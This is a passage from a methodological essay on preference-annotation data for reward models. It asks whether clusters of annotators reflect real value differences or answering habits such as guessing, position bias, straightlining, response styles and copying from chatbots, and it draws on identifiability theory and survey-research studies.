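A positive $\tau$ alone doesn't show that. Nobody in the guessers' population prefers B, but $\tau$ is still positive because some people follow the content and others don't. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues recommend personalising a model when $\tau$ is above 0.15 and ties are rare. The guessers' $\tau$ is 0.154, so the rule would recommend personalisation if they didn't call ties. If they did, it would recommend asking for more information, but a spammer may well ignore the tie button. Saravanan and colleagues chose the threshold only to illustrate their theory, but any practical rule based on $\tau$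 would need to account for unequal reliability.

The calculation also assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's chance of choosing A. If people with a shared leaning saw the same comparison twice, remembered their first answer and repeated it, 66% would choose A both times, and they would look even more divided than the real minority. Using a different comparison the second time avoids this, but then researchers must assume that the two comparisons are alike.

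### A habit that looks like a minority

In a fourth population, 26.7% of people always choose whichever response appears first, and everyone else chooses A with probability 0.9. A appears second both times. Again 66% choose A on each comparison, and 59.4% choose it on both, close to the 57.0% in the population with a real minority. With 400 people, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish these figures reliably.

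A larger study could distinguish 59.4% from 57.0%. But it couldn't tell the first-pickers from a 26.7% minority who sincerely preferred B every time, however many comparisons each person answered.

Randomising the order breaks the likeness, as long as the dataset records which response appeared first:

| Population | Chooses A when it appears first | Chooses A when it appears second |
|---|---|---|
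| Real minority | 66% | 66% |
| First-pickers | 92.7% | 66% |

If the dataset doesn't record the order, randomisation still prevents a false minority from forming, but it doesn't reveal the habit.

Reversing the order for the same person also changes the correlation between their answers. In the population with a real minority, someone who chooses A once has an 86% chance of choosing it again. Among the first-pickers and their attentive colleagues, someone who chooses A when it appears first has a 64% chance of choosing it when it appears second, slightly below the average of 66%.

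In general, correlation between one person's answers can separate guessing from stable differences, but separating a habit from a viewpoint requires varying the design. Saravanan and colleagues similarly note that $\tau$ may reflect lasting values or just different readings of the task.

A response's length is harder to vary than its position. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, distinguishes properties that change from one comparison to the next, such as position, from fixed properties of the items. A model can estimate the effect of position separately from an item's merit. But if each response has its own score, that score can absorb the effect of any fixed property. If a response is long, people who like its content and people who like long answers both raise its score. To separate these effects, researchers could write a shorter version with the same content,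 or assume that length has the same effect across many prompts.

### Reliability and strength of preference

Reward models have a similar problem with an annotator's reliability $\beta$, often called "rationality". Because $\beta$ multiplies the difference in scores, we can estimate only their product from the choices. If an annotator chooses A over B 90% of the time, the product is 2.2. This could mean a $\beta$ of 1 and a score difference of 2.2, or a $\beta$ of 2 and a difference of 1.1.

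Researchers usually assume each annotator's noise level. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the difference in utility by a noise level, which is set to 1 for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that learns from several people and treats each person's rationality as known. Setting one overall scale is harmless because scores have no natural unit, but assuming that everyone has the same $\beta$, or that each person's $\beta$ is known, is a claim about the annotators.

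Suppose one annotator chooses A 90% of the time on comparisons of a certain kind, and another does so 75% of the time. If the log-odds of choosing A equal an annotator's reliability times the difference between their scores for the two options, the products are 2.2 and 1.1. If both people have the same scores, the second is half as reliable. If their scores can differ, the second may read just as carefully but care half as much about the difference between the options. More answers would confirm the 90% and the 75% without showing which explanation is right.

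The direction of a preference is easier to identify than its strength, because a positive $\beta$ can't reverse a preference. However, Liu and colleagues allow $\beta$ to be any real number, including negative ones, and describe newer models in which it varies with the type of prompt. A model with both features could give the careful dissenter a $\beta$ of 1 on ordinary requests and −1 on risky ones. It would predict the dissenter's choices well but represent a minority view as negative reliability.

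The strength of each annotator's preference matters when developers want to know which response is better on average. Suppose 66% of people favour A by 5 points and 34% favour B by 10. B is then better by 0.1 points on average. If the minority favours B by only 5 points, A is better by 1.6. About 66% choose A in both cases, because people almost always choose the response they favour when the gap is this large. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the annotators, no method can reliably learn how responses rank by average reward.

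*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also measures how long people take to choose. Under a model that links speed to strength of preference, adding these times allows a consistent estimate of the population's average preference even when people's preferences differ. The link is plausible for attentive people, but someone who didn't read the responses can also answer quickly.

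In *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) wanted a model in which each crowd worker has a personal correct answer, but a difficult question can lead the worker to give a different one. They found that personal answers and difficulty could each explain all the variation in the responses. They therefore made workers share a limited set of preferences, which lets the model divide the variation between the two, though the division depends partly on that restriction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but doesn't assume that it measures annotation noise, because people can legitimately disagree.

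### How many answers does each person need to give?

Two answers per person separate the three populations in the 66% example, but they don't identify the groups in general. Suppose 53.8% of people always choose A and 46.2% choose it with probability 0.265. Then 66% choose A in their first answer and 57.0% choose it in both, as with the original 70/30 split. A third answer separates the two populations, since 51.1% choose A all three times in the original and 54.6% in the new one.

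If all comparisons are of the same kind, only the number of times a person chooses A matters, so $n$ answers per person give $n$ independent proportions. A population with $k$ groups has $k$ probabilities of choosing A and $k-1$ independent group shares, or $2k-1$ unknowns, so at least $2k-1$ answers per person are necessary. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) proves that this number is also sufficient, which means three answers for two groups and five for three.

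If the comparisons differ, the pattern of answers carries more information than the count. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that for latent class models with $r$ groups and two possible answers, this many answers per person is enough:

$$2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so the formula gives three answers for two groups, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. Researchers must know the number of groups in advance. The result is also "generic", meaning it can fail for a negligible fraction of the possible probability values.

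Identifying workers' reliabilities in a Dawid–Skene-type model also requires at least three informative workers. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that three are enough if the average reliability is positive.

Bradley–Terry models assume more about how choices relate to each other, so one comparison per person is sometimes enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two groups are generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons of at least five items. Five items form ten pairs, more than the nine unknowns: four relative scores in each group and the size of one group. Four items form only six pairs, fewer than the seven unknowns.

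A generic theorem can leave out special cases, including guessers, who give every item the same score, and a group that has the majority's ranking but follows it less reliably. The researchers suggest that people can reasonably assume these cases don't occur in practice. That seems risky when the question is whether a group differs in its values or only in its reliability. The theorem also needs comparisons among the same five items, whereas a prompt with two responses has only one pair.

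*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses another special case to show that single binary choices are not enough. If half the population has exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every comparison comes out at 50/50, just as if everyone were guessing. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) shows how several answers per person help with such groups. In models where choices depend on features of the items, one way to guarantee that the groups are identifiable is to require that no group's weights on those features are a combination of the other groups' weights. Groups with exactly opposite preferences violate this requirement, but it is unnecessary when each person gives at least three answers.

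Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose among three responses instead of two. Suppose half the people give A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse them. A comparison between any two of the responses still splits the vote evenly. When people choose among all three, A and C each get about 44% of the choices and B gets 12%, while guessing would give each a third. Under a linear reward model and with enough variety among the responses, one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences. This method doesn't rule out answering habits, though, because people would also avoid the middle response if the order never changed and half of them always clicked the top option while the other half always clicked the bottom one.

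*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* reports that many cases remain open for ordinary pairwise comparisons with more than two groups. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows how to recover the distribution of people's individual probabilities from $t$ answers each, without assuming a fixed number of groups. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

These theorems apply to the population as a whole, and classifying individual annotators can take more data. In the population with guessers, an annotator who chooses A three times in a row still has a 20% chance of being a guesser.

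### What public datasets contain

Many datasets don't record which answers came from the same person, so they can't provide even three or five linked answers per person. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) notes that the public datasets then available for studying diverse preferences left out annotator identifiers, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* still describes large datasets as often being anonymous or having too few answers per person. HelpSteer2 is anonymous, so it can't be used for any of the calculations above that link a person's answers.

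MultiPref identifies its annotators, who judged an average of about 176 pairs each. This is far more than three or five, but most of these pairs have little in common. A latent class model with two groups and a separate probability for each of the 10,000 pairs would have to estimate 20,000 probabilities from 40,000 answers. Researchers therefore have to connect the pairs through a reward model or a set of features, and any groups they find depend on that model being roughly right. *Crowd-PrefRL* discusses a method that infers a distribution of reward functions and used 7,500 preference pairs per user, more than forty times the MultiPref average.

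There is even less data on an annotator's views about a single subject. If 5% of the pairs involved risky requests, an average MultiPref annotator would have judged about nine of them. A guesser would have only a 0.2% chance of opposing the majority on all nine, so a dissenter who did that would stand out. But a guesser would have a 25% chance of opposing it on six or more, so disagreeing on six would be weak evidence of a minority view.

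## Which answering habits form clusters of their own?

A habit is most likely to form its own cluster when it makes different people give the same answers. Straightlining does this, and so does always picking the first response if everyone sees the same order. Guessers agree with each other no more often than with anyone else, so a method that groups people by agreement will spread them across clusters. A latent class model can still group guessers together, because it can give a class equal probabilities for every answer. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaire research, where psychologists have modelled such groups directly.

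### Response styles on a rating scale

Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting non-content-based response styles in survey data*, simulated several styles on a five-point agreement scale. Each style has fixed probabilities for the five answers, whatever the item is about:

| Style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees by default | 5% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Disagrees by default | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
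| Midpoint | 2.5% | 7.5% | 80% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Patterned, odd-numbered items | 5% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Patterned, even-numbered items | 35% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who agrees by default, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, will agree with both "this response is polite" and "this response is rude". The patterned style imitates people who move back and forth across the scale to look thoughtful. Arias and colleagues included it because people may not be able to answer at random without practice.

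Straightlining means giving the same answer every time. Straightliners can choose different answers from one another, so they may form several clusters, one for each popular option. Category preference is a looser habit of overusing one option without always choosing it.

People with an extreme style use both ends of the scale, but their choice of end can still depend on the item. An annotator who rates good responses 5 and bad ones 1 has read them, but their ratings will look very different from those of an equally careful annotator who rates the same responses 4 and 2.

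### Picking by position and calling ties

Annotators who don't engage with a preference comparison have no statement to agree with, so they may favour one position or the tie option instead. In the search-engine data that Venanzi and colleagues studied, about a third of the workers almost always answered "no preference".

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed the tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators had to say which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. When the researchers averaged several annotators' answers, Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with the rest even. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%. We would expect this if undecided annotators chose by position, but it doesn't prove that they did.

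Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. Annotators may be more impressed by whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the second explanation, but reading order could also have influenced the ratings.

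*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) has better evidence of a position effect, from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In August 2009, the site switched from ordering equally scored answers by age to ordering them randomly. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be smaller in a comparison of two responses.

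Position effects don't always appear. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) looked at students who compared projects they had given the same grade. The students favoured the projects they had seen last about as often as random shuffling would predict (p = 0.91), and the result was similar for the projects they had seen first.

An average position effect can't show whether everyone leans slightly one way or a few annotators always pick the same position, so researchers looking for a cluster need each annotator's figure. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) calculated order bias separately for each human annotator, as a share of 15 comparisons, before averaging.

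### A model with a careless class

Uglanova and colleagues sort respondents into an attentive class and a careless class by how their answers depend on the items. An attentive respondent $i$ has a level $\theta_i$ of the trait that the questionnaire measures, such as extraversion. For a single trait, the probability of choosing at least the $k$-th step above the lowest answer on item $j$ is:

$$P(x_{ij} \ge k \mid \text{attentive}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i + \beta_{jk})$$

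Here $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. It is negative for reversed items, such as "I prefer to be alone" in a test of extraversion. The thresholds $\beta_{jk}$ differ between items because some statements are easier to agree with than others. In the careless class, nothing depends on the item:

$$P(x_{ij} \ge k \mid \text{careless}) = \sigma(\zeta_i + \beta_k)$$

The thresholds are now equal across items, and $\zeta_i$ is the respondent's preference for higher or lower answers.

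This formula can describe several habits, depending on how much $\zeta_i$ varies between people. If it doesn't vary and the four thresholds are 1.39, 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39, everyone chooses each of the five answers with a probability of 20%. If $\zeta_i$ varies by hundreds and the thresholds are hundreds apart, nearly everyone sticks to a single answer throughout, which is straightlining. Moderate variation produces category preferences.

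To find out when the model works, Uglanova and colleagues simulated 500 people answering 5, 10 or 20 five-point items. In some datasets everyone was attentive, and in the others 10% were careless. They generated 200 datasets for each of 240 conditions, which also varied the type of carelessness, whether 40% of the items were reversed, how much the items differed in how easy they were to agree with, and how strongly the answers depended on the trait.

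When everyone was attentive, a standard comparison of model fit always favoured the model without a careless class. When some people were careless, the comparison reliably detected random answering if there were at least ten items or the items differed enough. Category preferences were harder to detect. Detecting them generally required both reversed items and large differences between items when there were five items, but either was enough when there were ten.

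The model correctly classified more than 90% of attentive people in every condition, but how many careless people it caught varied widely. On short questionnaires with similar items all worded in the same direction, it estimated that nearly 14% of people were careless when the true share was 10%. For classifying individuals, Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least 10 varied items if some are reversed, or at least 20 if none are.

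### Why the model undercounts straightliners

The model always detected that some straightliners were present, but it underestimated how many. When all items were worded in the same direction and depended strongly on the trait, the average estimate fell as low as 6%. Adding items made the undercount worse.

An attentive person with a strong opinion can also give the same answer every time. In one of the simulated questionnaires, which has five similar items that all depend strongly on extraversion ($\alpha_j = 2$), a very extraverted person ($\theta_i = 2.5$) has a 62% chance of answering 5 to all five. Answering 5 throughout is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. If two of the items were reversed, the same person would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

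Bad responses serve the same purpose in an annotation task as reversed items do in a survey. When some responses are clearly wrong, an annotator who rates everything 4 is easy to spot. This is harder when strong models wrote all the responses and most are good, because a careful annotator may also give a long run of 4s. In preference comparisons, varying the order of the responses makes it easier to spot annotators who always choose the same position.

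### Does the careless class contain careless people?

Uglanova and colleagues also applied their model to existing data from 2,076 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific and Qualtrics. The participants answered 50 personality items, ten for each of five traits, and half the items were reversed.

The model classed between 76.5% and 83.3% of people as attentive, depending on the trait. It classed 62.4% as attentive on all five traits and 8.4% on none. If carelessness on one set of items were unrelated to carelessness on another, these figures would have been about 33% and 0.03%. The model therefore found a tendency that persists across topics, which could be carelessness or a response style in people who read the items. The remaining 29% of people changed class between traits. Some of them may have paid attention to only part of the questionnaire, and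 the model may have misclassified others.

The participants also answered five attention checks, questions whose correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads them. The probability of being in the attentive class correlated only weakly with the number of checks passed (0.11 to 0.20), partly because 91% of people passed four or five checks, which left little variation to explain.

The differences between platforms were much larger. On the extraversion items, the model classed 47.0% of Mechanical Turk participants as attentive, compared with 88.1% on Prolific. When participants counted as attentive if they passed four attention checks, the figures were 85.6% and 96.9%. Other research had already found lower data quality on Mechanical Turk, so the gap supports reading the class as carelessness. It isn't conclusive, because the platforms might also attract people who use rating scales differently.

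A careless class can also combine people who have little in common. In *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for sliders, on which people mark a point along a line. It fits one distribution of answers to the whole careless class. If half of the class always drags the slider to the left end and half to the right, the fitted distribution has a peak at each end, although nobody in the class uses both. The researchers say they treat the class as a residual category and don't try to interpret its contents.

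Their model identified more careless respondents on sliders than on scales with fixed options. This is relevant to datasets such as PRISM, whose annotators rate responses on a slider from 0 to 100. Straightlining is also harder to detect on a slider, because someone who always aims for the same spot may record 71, 69 and 70.

### Consistent answers to meaningless questions

Clusters of answering habits can easily be mistaken for a meaningful trait. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) gave 548 people seven randomly invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", and asked how accurately each described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The same people also rated themselves on seven real adjectives related to extraversion, such as "talkative" and "bold".

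The invented words scored almost as high as the real extraversion words on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a set of items (0.89 against 0.91). A model in which all seven items reflect a single underlying trait, or factor, fitted the invented words almost perfectly and the extraversion words poorly. The invented-word questionnaire was therefore excellent by the usual statistical standards, although these don't show what it measured.

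A latent class model gave a better explanation. It found three groups:

| Group | Share of people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | 50.9% | spread across the scale |
| Disagrees by default | 40.7% | mostly 1 |
| Midpoint | 8.4% | mostly 3 |

A simplified calculation shows how these groups produce such a high alpha. Suppose that the second group always answers 1, the third always answers 3, and people in the first answer each item independently, with the frequencies that the researchers observed. The first group's average answer is then 2.6. Answers are still correlated across the whole sample, because someone who answers 1 probably belongs to the group that always answers 1. The covariance between any two items $i$ and $j$ is the variance of the group averages:

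$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \sum_g \pi_g (m_g - \bar m)^2 \approx 0.67$$

Here $\pi_g$ is a group's share of the people, $m_g$ is its average answer, and $\bar m$ is the overall average. Each item has a total variance of about 1.13, so every pair of items has a correlation $r$ of about 0.59. For $n$ items that all correlate equally, alpha is:

$$\alpha = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r} = \frac{7 \times 0.59}{1 + 6 \times 0.59} \approx 0.91$$

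This is very close to the 0.89 that Arias and colleagues found. A single factor also fits these correlations exactly. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items must equal the product of two numbers, one for each item, and here every item can have the same number, $\sqrt{0.59} \approx 0.77$. The factor would then rank people who always click 3 above people who always click 1, as if they had more of some trait.

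Members of the random-like group chose 2 for 44% of their answers and 5 for only 2%, whereas truly random answering would have given each option about 20%. Real guessers may therefore form a clearer cluster than simulated ones.

For the extraversion words, by contrast, a single factor fitted better than any number of classes the researchers would have accepted. Comparing the two kinds of model can therefore reveal that a supposed trait is really a set of groups, but not whether those groups reflect habits or values. In this experiment, we know the answers didn't reflect an understanding of the items because the items had no meaning.

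However, people can give a meaningless question a meaning. In another experiment, the researchers gave 610 people eight statements about whether a person can change their "gavagai", a made-up word. Afterwards, 81% said they had given the word a meaning, such as intelligence or personality. These people answered consistently, with alphas of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.55 for those who gave it no meaning. But many of them were answering different questions from one another, as annotators may do when each has their own idea of "helpful".

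### How a few people can create a second dimension

A small group of people who share an answering habit can change what researchers conclude about everyone else. Arias and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 5,928 people in the Netherlands to six items about optimism, half of them reversed. A single-factor model fitted badly, which suggested that optimism and pessimism were partly separate traits. The researchers then fitted a model with a class for careless respondents, much like Uglanova and colleagues' model, and removed the 6.5% of people it placed in that class.

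After the removal, RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit where lower is better, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The estimated strength of the relationship between the optimism and pessimism items rose from 0.62 to 0.90, so the answers of 387 people had produced most of the apparent second trait.

Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because the model removes people whose answers don't fit a single trait. A person who sincerely expects both very good and very bad things to happen would agree with both the optimistic and the pessimistic items, as would someone who agrees by default. The result shows that a small group can create a second dimension, but the fit statistics don't establish that its members were careless.

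In simulations, where Arias and colleagues knew who was careless, the method worked well when half the items were reversed, catching 60% to 86% of careless respondents and wrongly removing fewer than 5% of attentive ones. It did much worse without reversed items. In a simulated sample with no careless respondents, it flagged 13%, mostly people with moderately high to high levels of the trait. The researchers advise against using it on questionnaires without reversed items.

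Uglanova and colleagues' model comparison didn't wrongly detect careless people in simulations that had none. Their results probably differ from those of Arias and colleagues because they first tested whether a careless class was needed, while Arias and colleagues included one regardless. It makes sense to run the same kind of test on annotator clusters, since a method required to find two groups will return two even when the annotators don't form separate groups.

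### Extreme and midpoint styles

The careless class in these models ignores content, so it describes extreme and midpoint styles poorly when people do read the items. Huang (2016), in *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales*, models opinion and style together. In the basic version, the log-odds of choosing answer $j$ instead of the one below it are:

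$$\log\frac{P_{nij}}{P_{ni(j-1)}} = \alpha_i\theta_n - (\beta_i + \omega_n\tau_{ij})$$

Person $n$ has an opinion $\theta_n$ and a style $\omega_n$. Item $i$ has an overall difficulty $\beta_i$ and thresholds $\tau_{ij}$ between neighbouring answers. A small $\omega_n$ pushes the thresholds together, so a mild opinion is enough for the person to choose an answer at the end of the scale. A large $\omega_n$ spreads them out, which keeps the person's answers near the middle.

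For example, suppose that three people have the same moderately favourable opinion ($\alpha_i\theta_n - \beta_i = 1$) and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their answers would still be very different:

| Style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ($\omega = 0.2$) | 1% | 4% | 11% | 28% | 56% |
| Ordinary ($\omega = 1$) | under 1% | 6% | 26% | 42% | 26% |
| Midpoint ($\omega = 3$) | under 1% | 5% | 59% | 36% | 1% |

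The most likely answers are 5, 4 and 3. Someone who clusters people by ratings alone could easily conclude that the first person loves the response and the third is indifferent.

Huang's mixture model has three classes, for ordinary, extreme and midpoint styles, and $\omega_n$ can vary within the last two. He applied it to 2,363 students in Taiwan who had answered 44 five-point items about emotional intelligence. Three classes fitted better than one or two. Students' ranks under this model differed from their ranks under a standard model without response styles by an average of 180 to 191 places, depending on the subscale, and by more than 1,000 for some students. Huang had no independent measure of emotional intelligence, so he could not tell which ranking was right.

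Huang recommends fitting the model to at least 1,000 people and 20 items, because some fits failed with 500 people. He also required the ordinary class to be the largest, so the model can't produce a result in which most people have an extreme or midpoint style.

Forced choices between two responses avoid this problem unless annotators also report how strongly they prefer one. Wang and colleagues trained one of their reward models with "much better" weighted three times as heavily as "slightly better". They averaged the annotators' answers first, which dilutes any one person's style, but a group of annotators who favor the ends of the scale would still influence the model more than equally opinionated people who stay near the middle.

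### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also paste the task into a chatbot and copy its answer. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models for writing tasks.

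The most direct evidence suggests that such answers are much rarer across online research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with their 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

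The figures are compatible because a researcher needs to see only one suspicious answer to count among the 44, and because people have more reason to use a chatbot for writing than for clicking. Still, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones.

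If 1% of annotators used a chatbot, a project like MultiPref, with 227 annotators, would have about two chatbot users, too few to form a noticeable cluster. The share may be higher in preference annotation, because Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. Each chatbot user could also contribute many judgements.

Annotators who copy their answers from the same chatbot would look like a group with a shared view. If the chatbot gives its usual answer 90% of the time, two people who copy it will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, even if neither reads them.

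Annotators who copy a chatbot's answers would probably look competent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the study's main human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other. A separate group of 165 crowd workers agreed with the main annotators less. A model of annotator quality might therefore score chatbot copiers higher than honest crowd workers.

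This can also happen when annotators hand over only part of the task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed some of their 410 annotators a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. These annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. They also became more confident but no faster, so checking for unusual speed would not have identified them.

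Annotators who copy a chatbot could also form a cluster that favours the first response, even if none of them has that habit. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve language models as judges, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in both orders in 4.2%. They also chose the longer response slightly more often than people did.

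Software that detects AI-written text is little help when the answer is a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting a chatbot's labels too and measuring how far annotators agree beyond what those labels explain. On the pairs where the chatbot chose response A, two people who always copy it will both have chosen A every time, so one person's answers give no further information about the other's. Two careful people with a shared view will sometimes reject the chatbot's choice, and often on the same pairs. The method works only if the researchers' chatbot answers much like the one the annotators used. It would also give a low score to a careful annotator who agrees with the chatbot on nearly everything.

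## What do clusters found in preference data track?

Clusters found in preference data track any pattern in people's choices that helps a model predict them. In one well-documented case, the pattern reflected political ideology. More often, nobody has tested whether the groups differ in taste, habit, how carefully they answered, or the questions they asked. A preference for longer answers is the hardest to interpret, because an annotator may enjoy detail, take it as a sign of quality, or pick the longer text without reading it.

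### How the groups form

The simplest method alternates between two steps. Suppose there are $K$ groups, each with its own reward function $r_k$, and annotator $i$ chose response $a_{ij}$ over $b_{ij}$ for prompt $x_{ij}$. The first step puts each annotator in the group whose reward function makes their choices most probable:

$$f(i) = \arg\max_k \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},a_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},b_{ij})\big)$$

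The second step refits each $r_k$ to the choices of its current members. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a version that begins with $K$ random variations on the ordinary single reward model and stops when no annotator changes groups. Different starting points can produce different groups.

Neither step requires the groups to disagree. Suppose two reward functions favour the same response in each of ten pairs, but the first gives it a 90% chance of being chosen and the second only 60%. An annotator who chooses the favoured response eight times fits the first function better, while one who chooses it seven times fits the second. The two groups have the same ranking and differ only in how consistently they follow it. Liu and colleagues describe this difference with $\beta$.

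Other methods learn a list of numbers, or vector, for each annotator instead of assigning them to a group. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for person $h$ as:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{d} w_{hm}\,\phi_m(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_m$ describe the response and are the same for everyone, while the weights $w_{hm}$ show how much person $h$ likes or dislikes each feature. The model learns both from the choices during training, so the features have no names. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the model learns only $d$ weights, which takes a few dozen comparisons or fewer.

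Reliability affects these vectors too, because doubling all of a person's weights has the same effect as doubling their $\beta$. Clustering the vectors by distance therefore partly sorts people by consistency. Comparing only the vectors' directions avoids this, but a guesser's estimated weights are small errors around zero, so their direction is arbitrary and the guesser can end up in any group.

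In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned vectors for 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and split the annotators into two groups. They don't say what distinguishes the groups. The groups' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

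The reported similarities between annotators' vectors are weak evidence that the annotators form groups at all. With eight numbers per vector, the closest pair listed had a similarity of 0.80, but if 21 such vectors pointed in random directions, we would expect about one of the 210 pairs to exceed that. With 16 numbers per vector, where chance similarities are smaller, the closest pair listed reached only 0.45.

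### Profiles written in the language of values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* has some of the strongest evidence that clusters can reflect opinions. In its method, a language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of values that might explain them. A second model uses that description to predict the person's other ratings. To form clusters, the researchers sampled 100 descriptions and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted ratings when each person received the most suitable description in the set. People with the same description form a cluster, which takes the description as its label.

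The researchers measured usable information as the drop in prediction error when the model is given information about the rater. Two clusters kept more than half of this usable information on DICES, in which 160 people judged the toxicity of 990 conversations, and on part of OpinionQA, a US opinion survey with about 10,000 respondents. Eight clusters predicted roughly as well as a separate description for each person. Clusters kept much less on two other large datasets, one about hate speech and one about moral judgements.

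On OpinionQA, one of the two clusters consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of self-described liberals, although the method had no data on anyone's ideology. The DICES clusters didn't correspond to any rater characteristic recorded in the dataset. With four clusters, each had about the same demographic mix. With two, the description of one cluster mentioned "High tolerance for offensive language" and the description of the other mentioned "Sensitivity to potential harm". Both are plausible attitudes, but the first description would also fit someone who clicks "not toxic" by default, and the second would fit someone who flags by default.

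On PRISM, the descriptions contrasted people who appreciate simplicity with people who appreciate nuanced and comprehensive answers. The annotator in the earlier example who chose by length would probably receive the second description. Because the first model is meant to describe values, it will also describe a habit as a value. The researchers acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily.

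The researchers also tested whether the descriptions make sense by asking a language model which of two descriptions went with which set of predicted answers. The model was right 80% of the time on PRISM and 90–96% of the time on the other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the predictions follow from the wording of the descriptions, but not that the descriptions are true of the raters. The researchers didn't ask the raters about this, but suggest doing so in future work.

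### Matching clusters to politics and education afterwards

In an earlier project, *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) made this kind of comparison the main test of their clusters. They chose two political datasets because annotators' declared politics should largely match how they label. In one, 784 people judged whether sentences from the news were biased. In the other, 398 people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming.

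The researchers trained a model to predict each annotator's label for each text and then clustered the model's internal representations. Each representation stands for one annotator's reaction to one text, so the same person can appear in several clusters. The researchers called a cluster "prototypical" if its political or educational make-up differed from the whole dataset's by at least 10%.

In the best-performing setup on the news data, 7 of 19 clusters stood out on politics and 4 on education. Some of these may be due to chance, since a random group of 40 annotators would have about a 15% chance of being ten percentage points off in its share of right-leaning members alone. In other setups, none of the clusters stood out. Some clusters had formed around annotators' ID codes or sentence similarity, so they reflected neither politics nor answering habits.

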